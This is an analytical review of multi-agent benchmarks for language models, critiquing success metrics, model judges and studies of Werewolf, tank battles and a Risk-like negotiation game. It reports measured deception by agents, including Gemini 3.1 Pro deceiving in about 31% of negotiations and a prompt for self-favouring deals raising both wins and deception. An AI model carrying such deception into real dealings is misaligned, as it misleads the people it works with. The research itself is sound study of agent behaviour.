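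Shu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem that MultiAgentBench had with tool calls in Minecraft by combining several actions into one call. A call to "harvest", for example, makes the agent walk to a tree, cut it and pick up the wood, which leaves the model to decide what to do and with whom.

They report three measures:

- Success rate: the share of tasks in which the team met every requirement.
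- Partial success: the average share of checkpoints reached, such as three of five logs collected. A completed task counts as 100%.
- Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE): the share of all the agents' actions that helped to bring about the success. A failed task counts as 0.

To calculate CCE, a model judge (GPT-4.1) first marks the action that achieved the goal, such as making the staff. It then works backward through the rounds, marking each earlier action that enabled one already marked, such as handing over the sticks. In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, which gives a CCE of 0.44.

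Specialists score better on CCE than on the milestone KPI. If three agents each do a different part of a job and waste no actions, their CCE is 1.00, while their KPI would be 0.33 with one contributor per milestone. Even a well-organised team may score below 1.00 on CCE, because every agent has to call a function in every round, so a wizard waiting for sticks adds actions that the judge may count as useless.

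The results for five models were as follows:

| Model | Success rate | Partial success | Partial success in failed tasks | CCE, all tasks | CCE, successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 71.5% | 41% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 62.7% | 32% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 38.0% | 45.3% | 12% | 0.128 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 62.6% | 42% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
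| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 43.5% | 29% | 0.125 | 0.63 |

(The column for failed tasks follows from the two before it. The last column's values for Muse-Glimmer and DeepSeek come from dividing CCE by the success rate.)

These are mostly smaller, cheaper models, and by October 2026 their developers had released much stronger ones. The best success rate, 52%, is therefore weak evidence of what leading models could do.

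Partial success scores can separate agents with similar completion rates. Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5 Mini completed about the same number of tasks, but in the tasks they failed, GPT-5 Mini reached 42% of the checkpoints on average and Muse-Glimmer reached 12%. A developer might try to help GPT-5 Mini with the final steps and Muse-Glimmer with getting started. Whether partial progress is worth anything depends on the task. An agent that collects four of the five sticks needed for a staff has made a sensible start but can't make the staff yet.

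CCE over all tasks largely reflects the success rate, because it counts every action in a failed task as useless. Shu and colleagues conclude from the CCE of 0.320 that less than a third of actions contribute to success even with the best model, and that the great majority are wasted. This is misleading, because much of the apparent waste comes from failed tasks. In the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed, about 61% of its actions contributed. DeepSeek's CCE over all tasks is less than half of Gemini's, yet the two are about equally efficient when they succeed. CCE over successful tasks is a better measure of how the agents worked together, but it is still an imperfect way to compare models, since a weaker model may succeed only in easier tasks.

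The judgements behind CCE seem fairly reliable. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 actions (82%), and Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.64. Two model judges agreed with each other to a similar degree, and three different judges ranked the four tested models in the same order. However, the check against human judgement was small, and the judges were told to count any action that was even somewhat helpful. Shu and colleagues therefore treat CCE as an upper limit on useful work.

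Sending more messages did not reliably lead to success. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 per task, while Gemini 3 Flash sent 11. Shu and colleagues classified 61 communication errors in Gemini's messages. The most common type, with 23 cases, was outdated or redundant information, such as asking for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

### Did the team help?

AgentWorld also includes a comparison that is missing from MultiAgentBench's Minecraft, database and coding results. Shu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash under several other conditions:

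| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random actions, without a model | 5.7% |
| Team with a plan written by people, but no messages | 17.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| One agent reads all messages and coordinates the team | 60.0% |

They compare these figures with the normal team's 52.0% on all 100 tasks. But almost all the figures correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, and Shu and colleagues used a 35-task subset for other tests. The right comparison is probably the normal team's score on that subset, which was 54.3%, or 19 tasks. A single agent completed 10 tasks, and a team with a coordinator completed 21.

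The gap between 10 and 19 tasks is fairly good evidence that working as a team helped. Part of the gap may come from the number of actions, because three agents can take three actions per round and a single agent only one. Messages also helped, since the team without them completed only 8 tasks. The coordinator's advantage of two tasks is too small to support a firm conclusion.

More surprisingly, the human-written plan did not help teams that could not communicate, though the difference was again only about two tasks. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with a fixed plan got stuck when a teammate fell behind, because they could not find out or adjust.

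Success depended on the agents' knowledge as well as their teamwork. Each agent normally receives notes on the relevant recipes, monsters and locations. Without these notes, the success rate on the subset fell from 54.3% to 29.4%, almost as much as it did without messages. A team that shares information and divides the work sensibly can therefore still fail in AgentWorld because its agents do not know how to make a staff.

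## Scoring how well agents communicate and plan

MultiAgentBench rates teamwork separately from the result, because a well-organised team can still fail if its tool calls do not work, and a single agent doing everything can make a disorganised team succeed. A model judge rates communication and planning separately, each from 1 to 5, and the coordination score is the average of the two ratings multiplied by 20. For example, a team with 4 for communication and 3 for planning scores 3.5 × 20 = 70.

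### What the judge sees and rates

The judge has a separate prompt for each rating, with its own information and its own five criteria:

| | Communication | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Task, agents' profiles, relations between agents, task results, messages | Agents' profiles, plans from all iterations |
| Criterion 1 | Agents use results to make good decisions | Task assignments are clear |
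| Criterion 2 | Messages are clear and precise | Roles are clear |
| Criterion 3 | Messages fit the relations between agents | The workload is reasonable and suits the profiles |
| Criterion 4 | Messages fit the agents' profiles | Planning leads to progress |
| Criterion 5 | Communication helps the task along | Plans use effective strategies for cooperating and competing |

The judge gives one combined score for all five criteria, where 5 means exceptional, 3 adequate and 1 very poor. A communication score of 3 could mean that the agents wrote clear messages that had no effect, or wrote confusing ones and still completed the task.

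Because the communication judge is given the task results, its rating is not independent of success. If two Minecraft teams sent identical messages but one team's tool calls kept failing, that team could get a lower rating, since two of the five criteria concern decisions and progress. So if successful teams tend to get high coordination scores, the scoring method itself would be part of the reason. The influence may be limited, however, because the prompt does not include the final task score, and the results it does include may be the agents' own accounts of what they achieved.

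The planning judge doesn't receive the task results, although its fourth criterion is whether planning led to progress. It doesn't receive the task description either, so unless the plans restate the task, the judge can assess whether an assignment is clear but not whether it suits the task.

Agents also earn points for staying in character. If a bargaining profile describes an agent as distrustful and aggressive, an evasive reply fits the profile even if it makes a deal harder to reach.

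If the agents send no messages, the communication rating is 0. A silent team can therefore score at most 50 for coordination, even if it plans perfectly and a clear division of labour makes talking unnecessary. This rule may explain some of the low scores in the database tasks, where two models have a coordination score of exactly 40.00. Planning ratings of 4 with no messages would give that score, but so would ratings of 2 for both communication and planning, and the main results table gives only the average.

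### Does coordination go with success?

Zhu and colleagues write in the caption of their main results table that the coordination score is a good indicator of the task score because, they say, the same model scores highest on both in three scenarios. The table shows this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf.

| Scenario | Highest task score | Highest coordination score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
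| Research | GPT-4o-mini (84.13) | Llama-3.3-70B (72.00) | −0.6 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o-mini (33.60) | Llama-3.1-70B (75.00) | −0.5 |
| Database | Llama-3.1-70B (53.00) | GPT-3.5-turbo (60.89) | −0.1 |
| Coding | GPT-4o-mini (65.10) | GPT-3.5-turbo (76.20) | −1.0 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o-mini (74.47) | GPT-4o-mini (74.20) | 0.3 |
| Werewolf | Llama-3.3-70B (36.33) | Llama-3.3-70B (76.30) | 0.9 |

(The last column follows from the published scores. It is 1 if the two scores put the five models in the same order and −1 if the orders are exactly reversed.)

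Two matches in six scenarios would be weak evidence that the two scores are related. If they were unrelated, each scenario would have a one in five chance of a match, and two or more matches would occur about a third of the time.

Across the full rankings, coordination scores and results are negatively correlated in four of the six scenarios. In coding, the ranking by program quality is the exact reverse of the ranking by coordination score. With only five models, these correlations are very uncertain. Chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.9, in either direction, about once in 12 attempts. The table is therefore poor evidence that good coordination harms results, but it clearly does not support the claim that the coordination score indicates success.

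Across all six scenarios, GPT-3.5-turbo has the highest average coordination score of the five models (67.4) but the lowest average task score (43.9). GPT-4o-mini has the highest average task score (52.7) but ranks fourth on coordination (59.6).

The most extreme case is Llama-3.1-70B in Minecraft, which has the highest coordination score, 75.00, and the lowest task score, 0.21. Zhu and colleagues conclude that coordination cannot make up for a model's weakness at carrying out the work. This is a reasonable explanation of the low task score, because more than half of the model's tool calls failed, but it does not explain the high coordination score. The communication judge was given the results of a team that had built almost nothing, yet the communication and planning ratings averaged 3.75, not far below "very good".

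The judge may reward messages that sound cooperative. Zhu and colleagues print a Minecraft transcript in which one agent asks another for help designing auxiliary blocks. The other agrees, and both then keep offering each other the same help in almost the same words. The remaining 15 iterations contain no messages. The researchers present this as bad communication, but every message is clear, polite and suited to collaborators, so the exchange could score well on three of the five criteria.

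Struggling teams may also need to communicate more. In AgentWorld, GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini 3 Flash and completed fewer tasks. If a judge gives credit for asking questions and reassigning work, a team that needs to do a lot of both could outscore a team that finishes its tasks with little discussion.

Careful readers can disagree about what good communication is. In another printed transcript, two research agents discuss tensor decomposition, a way of breaking large tables of data into simpler parts. Zhu and colleagues label it a good case and praise the agents for exploring the topic in depth. Yet their appendix also contains a critique that matches this conversation, down to the proposed methods, and describes excessive repetition and a lack of real progress.

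### Human ratings of the same games

To test the judge, Zhu and colleagues recruited six annotators familiar with research on language processing. The annotators rated communication and planning in 60 Werewolf tasks, using the same instructions and information as GPT-4o, the judge for Werewolf. Two annotators rated each task, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

| Model | Communication: people | Communication: judge | Planning: people | Planning: judge |
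|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.00 |

For GPT-4o-mini, people rate communication at 3.61 and the judge rates it at 3.00, a gap of 0.61. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.38. Zhu and colleagues give 0.38 as the largest gap and conclude from it that the judge captures quality reliably.

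That difference changes how the models compare. On the 100-point scale, GPT-4o-mini trails GPT-3.5-turbo by only 2.5 points in the human ratings (69.4 to 71.9) but by 17.5 points in the judge's ratings (60.0 to 77.5).

The judge also gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B the same communication score, exactly 3.00, although the human annotators rated GPT-4o-mini a full point higher. Both models also scored exactly 3.00 for planning, so the judge probably gave a 3 to nearly every one of their games. In the main results, three of the five models have Werewolf coordination scores between 60.0 and 60.6. The high correlation of 0.9 in that scenario therefore depends partly on how the judge ordered three models that it barely distinguished.

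The judge exaggerated the differences in planning scores. Its averages range from 3.00 to 3.89, while the human averages range from 3.06 to 3.44.

The preprint mentions three kinds of correlation between the human and automatic ratings but reports no values for them, and it does not report how often two annotators agreed. Because the annotators saw the same information as the judge, both may have rated winning teams more generously, so agreement between them would not show that either had rated communication independently of success.

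The preprint compares the judge with human raters only in Werewolf, an unusual scenario because its players have secret roles and good reasons to withhold information. A judge that rates their messages accurately might still do badly with messages about database locks. The conference version adds the larger check of 360 samples. Closer agreement with human raters would make the ratings more credible as descriptions of teamwork, but the ratings would still track the task scores poorly.

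### How reliable are newer judges?

Better judges than GPT-4o are now available, and two 2026 studies measured how well they assess agents' work. The results suggest that these judges are good at answering narrow yes-or-no questions about a text but much less reliable at deciding whether an agent has succeeded.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 questions, each asking whether an agent's output meets one criterion. In one example, the criterion is that a coding assistant does not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refuses to show a user a secret key but cites the hidden rule as the reason, so a judge that looks only at the refusal wrongly passes it.

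Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on criteria the output meets and criteria it fails, so guessing scores 50.

| | Research reports | Transcripts of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
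| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human raters, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges were about as accurate as individual human raters. Transcripts were harder to judge than reports, which is relevant to the coordination judge because it also reads records of what agents did. A transcript contains failed attempts and later repairs, so the evidence for one answer may be spread across several places.

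MultiAgentBench's criteria are probably harder to apply than those of Peng and colleagues, who removed about 6% of their original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that called for subjective preferences or combined several conditions. Answering "Were communications clear and unambiguous?" requires much more subjective judgment than checking whether an assistant revealed an instruction. The coordination judge also has to turn five such answers into a single score on a scale.

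Asking a model to judge several criteria at once can also reduce its accuracy. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding transcript into one request, all six models they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. With research reports, the changes were small and mixed. These models gave a separate answer for each criterion, so the comparison with MultiAgentBench is not exact, but the results suggest that one request per criterion would be safer for long transcripts.

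The choice of judge matters even among the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different mistakes, and on coding transcripts the average overlap between two models' errors was only 20.6%. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with these transcripts, treating optional steps as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Two benchmarks with the same rubric could therefore rank teams differently because they use different judges.

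The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. An instruction to require explicit and complete evidence raised one model's score on coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer helped, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Repetition removes only random variation, so it would not correct a judge that consistently mistakes politeness for coordination.

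Reading a transcript may also be the wrong way to check what happened. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 516 records of agents that had searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. The judges had to decide whether the work was successful. Each judge received an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of real successes it passed.

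Judges that could only read the record scored between 53.5 and 75.1. A judge that passed everything would score 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. Shi and colleagues then let two models use tools to inspect the files, web pages or documents directly. GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3, which put DeepSeek ahead of every model that could only read. Extra reasoning was less useful. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at medium, and DeepSeek did not improve.

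The judge that scores coordination in MultiAgentBench can only read text, so if a Minecraft agent writes that it has placed a block, the judge cannot check the building site for it. Access to the site would help the judge score the criteria about progress, but not those about clarity or roles.

### Experiments with structure, planning and time

Zhu and colleagues used the coordination score to compare ways of organising a team. On the research tasks, the graph structure gave the best results, and the star had a similar task score. The tree ranked last on both coordination and task score.

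The graph also used the fewest tokens, but by how much is unclear. The chart rescales token use so that the structure with the lowest use is at 0 and the one with the highest is at 100. The highest would appear at 100 whether it used 5% more tokens than the others or five times as many.

Cognitive planning had the highest coordination score of the planning methods. Chain of thought had the highest task score, with cognitive planning close behind. The abstract reports a 3% gain in milestones for cognitive planning, but this does not match the planning chart.

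The gain in coordination scores may come partly from the form of the plans. Cognitive planning produces explicit expectations and reviews of progress, which a planning judge looks for. The judge might therefore score these plans higher even if the agents worked no better. The researchers could have tested this by hiding the written expectations from the judge and checking whether the advantage remained.

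Zhu and colleagues suggest that group discussion did worst because too many planners interfere with each other, as in large organisations. They did not vary the number of planners, so the particular discussion prompt they used could also explain the result.

Coordination and task success also diverged in the Minecraft test of iteration limits. Both scores fell at 10 iterations, but only the task score recovered at 20. The teams with the most iterations apparently built more without communicating or planning any better, though the test covered only ten tasks.

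### Agents that choose their own roles

All of these experiments start from agents with fixed profiles. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) used eight models and more than 20,000 runs to test whether teams do better if agents choose their own roles. The tasks were artificial office problems, ranging from a simple security review to a conflict between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance director.

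A model judge rated each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

| Method | How agents divide the work | 8 GPT-4.1-mini agents | 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
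| Sequential | Agents take turns, read all the work finished so far, and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce their intended roles, then decide | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | All agents decide at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

The sequential method was best with both models. Dochkina reports that it beat central coordination by 14% and full autonomy by 44%, but these figures come from different experiments, the first with larger Claude teams and the second with smaller GPT-4.1-mini teams. The advantages were about 0.4 and 0.9 of a point per criterion on the judge's four-point scale.

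Dochkina attributes the advantage to the information agents have when they choose. A sequential agent can read a finished risk assessment and decide to write the budget instead. Under the shared method, several agents may write the risk assessment because none can see what the others are doing. The coordinator avoids this duplication, but the whole team then depends on one agent's plan.

This result can be reconciled with MultiAgentBench, where a decentralised structure did best, if performance depends on whether agents know what their teammates have already done rather than on whether someone is in charge. Agents in MultiAgentBench's graph can discover duplicated work by exchanging messages over several iterations, which agents under the shared method cannot do. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

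Autonomy did not help every model. In a separate test with eight agents, letting them choose roles freely raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's quality score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered the score of GLM-5, an open model, from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation requires a strong model and that weaker ones need a fixed structure. This is weak evidence for a general threshold, since Claude's gain was less than a tenth of a rating point per criterion. GLM-5 also did better with the sequential method than with a coordinator (0.800 against 0.713), so it could use at least some freedom well.

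The best model also depended on the set-up. In another series, with 32 agents in predesigned structures, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689. Claude scored 0.875 under the sequential method, and Dochkina takes the difference as a sign that strong models benefit from freedom. However, the number of agents also differed, and the 0.875 applies to only one level of difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freedom.

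Like MultiAgentBench, the study relies on model judges, and it did not check any of their ratings against human ones. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may rate longer answers more highly. This could favour the sequential method if agents tend to extend the work they have just read, although the method outscored a coordinator with all three models in the larger test.

The study also claims that quality remains stable as teams grow, scoring 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. However, these runs used the easiest tasks, on which teams were already close to the maximum, and about 45% of the agents in the largest teams did nothing. The result shows that surplus agents can sit idle without lowering quality, but it doesn't show that 256 agents can work together. *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (2026), a benchmark in which agents sort data jointly, found that success dropped sharply as teams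 grew. Agents lost track of the shared state, followed different conventions and did not agree on when to stop.

If Dochkina is right about roles, MultiAgentBench's planning rubric may penalise good teams. Under the sequential method, 16 Claude agents took on 115 different roles over ten tasks, and some chose to sit out when they had little to add. A planning judge that looks for clear assignments and work that matches each agent's profile could mark such a team down for lacking both, even if its solutions were better.

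## Cooperating in order to beat an opponent

Agents in a contest may cooperate only because it helps them win. In Werewolf, the rules assign players to teams. In other games, rivals make a deal against a third player and may break it later. Both kinds of contest produce a clear winner, but the result is weak evidence of how well the agents cooperated.

### Hidden roles in Werewolf

The two sides in MultiAgentBench's version of Werewolf have different information. The werewolves know who their allies are, while the villagers know only their own roles. Three of the villagers' roles have special powers:

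- The Seer learns each night whether one chosen player is a werewolf.
- The Guard protects one player each night.
- The Witch has one antidote, which saves a player from a werewolf attack, and one poison, which kills a player.

At night the werewolves choose a victim and the players with special roles act. By day the survivors learn who died, discuss, and vote to expel a suspect. They also elect a sheriff, who has 1.5 votes and passes on the position at death. The villagers win once all the werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win once all the villagers are dead.

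When a Seer finds a werewolf, announcing it can get the werewolf expelled, but it also shows the other werewolves whom to kill next. The villagers may not believe the Seer, because a werewolf could make the same claim. The Guard and the Witch can keep the Seer alive if they know who the Seer is.

### Scoring one side against a fixed opponent

Zhu and colleagues score only the villagers, who always face werewolves played by GPT-4o. They argue that villagers need explicit teamwork to win, while werewolves can win through misdirection even if each acts mostly alone. On this view, measuring the werewolves' cooperation would not distinguish models well.

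They report no experiment that supports this. One test would be to stop the werewolves from consulting each other and check whether they still won as often. Some evidence suggests that werewolf teamwork varies between models. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), a study of a variant with an extra role, recorded how often the werewolves all voted for the same player. On the first day the rate was 60% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 65% for Llama-3.3-70B and 80% for GPT-4.1, and by the fourth day it was 100% for all three. The later figures may be inflated, since a lone surviving werewolf always counts as unanimous, and the rates do not show that voting together won games.

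The villagers' score doesn't measure how well a model deceives as a werewolf, which is a competitive skill. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) measures both sides, with separate win rates for models on the good team and on the werewolf team. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models play every role in about 31,500 games and estimated each model's skill in each role. They warn that raw win rates mix a player's skill with luck in the assignment of roles.

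In MultiAgentBench, one model plays the whole village, so its result doesn't depend on which teammates it happens to get. However, this setup doesn't test how the model would do with unfamiliar partners.

A fixed opponent, like a scripted partner, makes models easier to compare, but the ranking may depend on the opponent's habits, in this case how GPT-4o lies. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) held the werewolves' strategy constant while varying the villagers', then did the reverse. It ran only 30 matches per setting, so a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

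### The Werewolf task score

The task score is the average of two percentages. The first comes from simulations of a single day and night, which start from saved games between GPT-4o agents. The villagers receive a list of tasks, each with a number of points:

- Keep the Seer alive: 1 point.
- Vote out a werewolf: 2 points.
- Save a villager with the antidote, or kill a werewolf with the poison: 2 points. The Witch cannot do both in one night.

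The maximum is 5 points, apart from a bonus for saving a player with a special role. The completion rate is the number of points earned divided by the maximum. The second percentage is the share of full games that the villagers win, starting from the end of the first night. For Llama-3.3-70B, the calculation is

task score = (37.54 + 35.11) / 2 = 36.33.

| Villagers' model | Daily task completion | Full games won | Task score |
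|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.54% | 35.11% | 36.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.41% | 3.23% | 19.82 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 22.17% | 9.20% | 15.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.03% | 3.09% | 14.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.12% | 1.15% | 12.64 |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | Not reported | 24.73% | None |

The two 70B Llama models completed almost the same share of daily tasks, but one won about a third of its games and the other, Llama-3.1-70B, won almost none. Their average scores of 36.33 and 19.82 hide this difference, so a developer who saw only the averages might conclude that Llama-3.1-70B was about half as good at everything.

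Daily completion also depends partly on luck. If all the tasks are available and the werewolves happen to attack someone other than the Seer, the villagers get 1 point out of 5, or 20%, without achieving anything. The weakest models scored only slightly above 20%.

Zhu and colleagues say that they chose a balanced distribution of roles, but when GPT-4o played both sides, the villagers won only 24.73% of games. A village as capable as its opponents should therefore be expected to win about 25% of games, not 50%. Llama-3.3-70B won 35.11%, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it uses the special roles and the vote more effectively than GPT-4o does. The difference may be due to chance. The published averages fit 33 wins in 94 games for Llama-3.3-70B and 23 in 93 for GPT-4o, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in eight. Llama-3.3-70B's lead over the other four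 models is far too large to be luck, but those four are hard to rank by their wins because three of them won only one to three games each.

### The Seer who kept quiet

Zhu and colleagues describe one of GPT-4o's losses. On the first night the Seer, a player called Summer, discovered that Lucy was a werewolf. Summer did not tell the village and decided against running for sheriff because she thought the attention would make her a target. The werewolves attacked her anyway. The Witch could have saved her but kept the antidote for a more important moment, and the villagers lost.

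Zhu and colleagues blame excessive caution and a lack of trust. That fits the Seer's reasoning, but the Witch's decision has a simpler explanation. She wrote that she had no information about Summer's importance, which was true because Summer had told nobody. In her reasoning, she also called the same night both the first and the second, so confusion may have contributed.

Summer had reason to fear exposure. In a game that Llama-3.3-70B won, the Witch revealed his role and became sheriff, and the Seer later announced her role and her findings. Speaking up got them both killed by the werewolves, but it probably won the game for their team. The Witch had passed the sheriff's position to the Seer, who passed it to the last villager. That villager used the sheriff's extra half vote to expel the last werewolf.

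MultiAgentBench's daily tasks reward keeping the Seer alive as well as expelling werewolves, so a silent Seer who survives still earns the village a point. *Game Arena* instructs players to put the team's victory above individual survival, which makes self-protection a less likely explanation for a Seer's silence.

Zhu and colleagues use these games to support their claims about emergent behaviour, which they call "aha-moments" and describe as promising for "AGI-level collaboration". One transcript can show that an agent is capable of withholding a finding, but not how often this happens or whether it usually loses games. Deciding what to reveal is also a normal part of Werewolf. Some of the claims go beyond the printed cases. Zhu and colleagues write that the Witch moves from hoarding to taking risks, but the Witch in the winning game took his risk on the first day, and the printed extracts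 never show him using a potion.

Counting a behaviour over many games is more informative than reading a single transcript. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) played 14,000 games of Mini-Mafia, which reduces the contest to one discussion among the culprit, a detective who knows who the culprit is, and an ordinary villager. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of games, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of games. Zhu and colleagues print a Werewolf transcript in which a Llama-3.1-8B Seer announces its role on the first day but offers no findings, and the village expels it. Someone who read only that transcript might think the model reveals its role too readily.

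Mini-Mafia also removes a good reason for the detective to stay silent. The game ends after one vote, so the detective has no later night to survive and loses nothing by speaking. Silence is therefore much more likely to be a mistake in Mini-Mafia than in Werewolf.

Speaking up works only if someone listens. Costa and Vicente express this with a formula for p, the culprit's chance of winning:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

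Here m is the culprit's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective is better by one unit (m − d = −1) and v = 2, the culprit wins about 12% of games. If v = 0, the villager votes at random and the culprit wins 50%, regardless of the detective's skill. Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly in 50.6% of games, which is close to random, while Grok 3 Mini did so in 85.7%. The win rate alone therefore does not show whether a village lost because its Seer hid a finding or because nobody acted on what the Seer disclosed.

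### BattleAgentBench: from one tank to shifting alliances

An earlier benchmark tried to separate such causes by adding one difficulty at a time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BattleAgentBench*, had models control tanks in a simple video game with seven stages:

| Stage | Agents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Reach a base |
| 2 | 1 | Reach a base among tanks that move and shoot at random |
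| 3 | 2 | Destroy an enemy base together with a partner |
| 4 | 2 | Destroy a rival's base |
| 5 | 4 | Fight in two fixed teams |
| 6 | 4 | Fight alone, with temporary alliances |
| 7 | 8 in 4 teams, or 6 in 3 | Fight in fixed teams that can also form temporary alliances |

(For stage 7, the description and the table of settings give different numbers.)

The early stages help to interpret the later ones. In stage 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved 13.7 units closer to the base, an agent that moved at random got 1.0 unit closer, and Llama3-8B ended up 1.4 units farther away. If a model cannot steer towards a base, its low score in a team battle is weak evidence that it is unwilling or unable to cooperate.

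From stage 3 onwards, agents score 1 point for hitting a tank and 5 for hitting a base. Defending the team's own base is part of the goal but earns no points, so an agent that guards it while its partner attacks contributes to the score only indirectly.

A fixed model, Yi-1.5-9B, again controls the opponents. It is small and was poor at reaching the base in the first two stages. This matters most in stage 6, where the tested model controls one tank and Yi-1.5-9B controls the other three, so every possible ally is a weak player. A tested model that ignores offers of an alliance in that stage may be right to do so.

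To measure the value of cooperation, Wang and colleagues repeated the last three stages without messages between agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score fell from 7.2 to 4.9 and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 4.1 to 3.8, while most other models did better. The researchers conclude that only these two models cooperated effectively. But Llama3-8B's score fell by 0.3 too, as much as GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers ran each stage only three times for Claude and the GPT models, so one extra hit on a base changes the average over the three stages by about 0.56. Only Claude's drop is large enough to suggest a real benefit, and it amounts to only about four hits.

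All these models are now old, but the design is still useful. It first tests whether an agent can play at all, then whether talking to others improves its result.

### Private deals between rivals

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies temporary alliances in a longer game based on the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two particular regions diagonally opposite each other, and the first to do so wins. Players see only their own territories and the neighbouring ones.

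Each turn, a player places new troops and can then attack neighbours, send troops to support a rival, or start one private negotiation of up to eight messages. Two rivals might share information about the board, plan an attack on a third, or agree not to attack each other. The rules don't enforce these deals, so the only penalty for breaking one is how the other players react.

Cooperation is useful because the objectives overlap to different degrees. Two players who need different regions can help each other for a long time, but only one of them can win. Agents read in their prompt that deals are non-binding and may change, and the tool for starting a negotiation is called "collude", so they may treat promises more lightly than they would in a different setting.

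O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games. In 82 of them, one of 40 volunteers from their university played against three agents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with an agent in the volunteer's place, once with a model drawn at random from a pool of six (the "reference agents") and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

| Measure | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
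|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises to receive troops, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations that included deception | Unknown | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about equally often but in different ways. People got almost six promises of troops for every one they gave, whereas Gemini promised about twice as much support as it received. People also walked away from negotiations more often. They reached a deal in 73.5% of their negotiations according to the tables, or 83.5% according to one passage of the text, compared with at least 94% for the agents.

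The abstract calls people "significantly less reliable partners" than agents, but this holds only for the comparison with Gemini. The gap between people and the reference agents (65.4% versus 70.2%) could easily be due to chance. The volunteers also knew that their opponents were machines, and might have been more generous or faithful to other people.

Gemini kept more of its agreements than the reference agents did and also deceived more often. Both are possible because an agent can keep a promise not to attack while hiding that it needs the other player's region to win.

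### Prompts that raised the win rate

O'Neill and colleagues then changed one player at a time, usually by adding a few sentences to its prompt, and left the other three as they were. Each version played from 162 starting positions.

| Change to one player | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – |
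| Keep to a single partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Propose deals that favour itself | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
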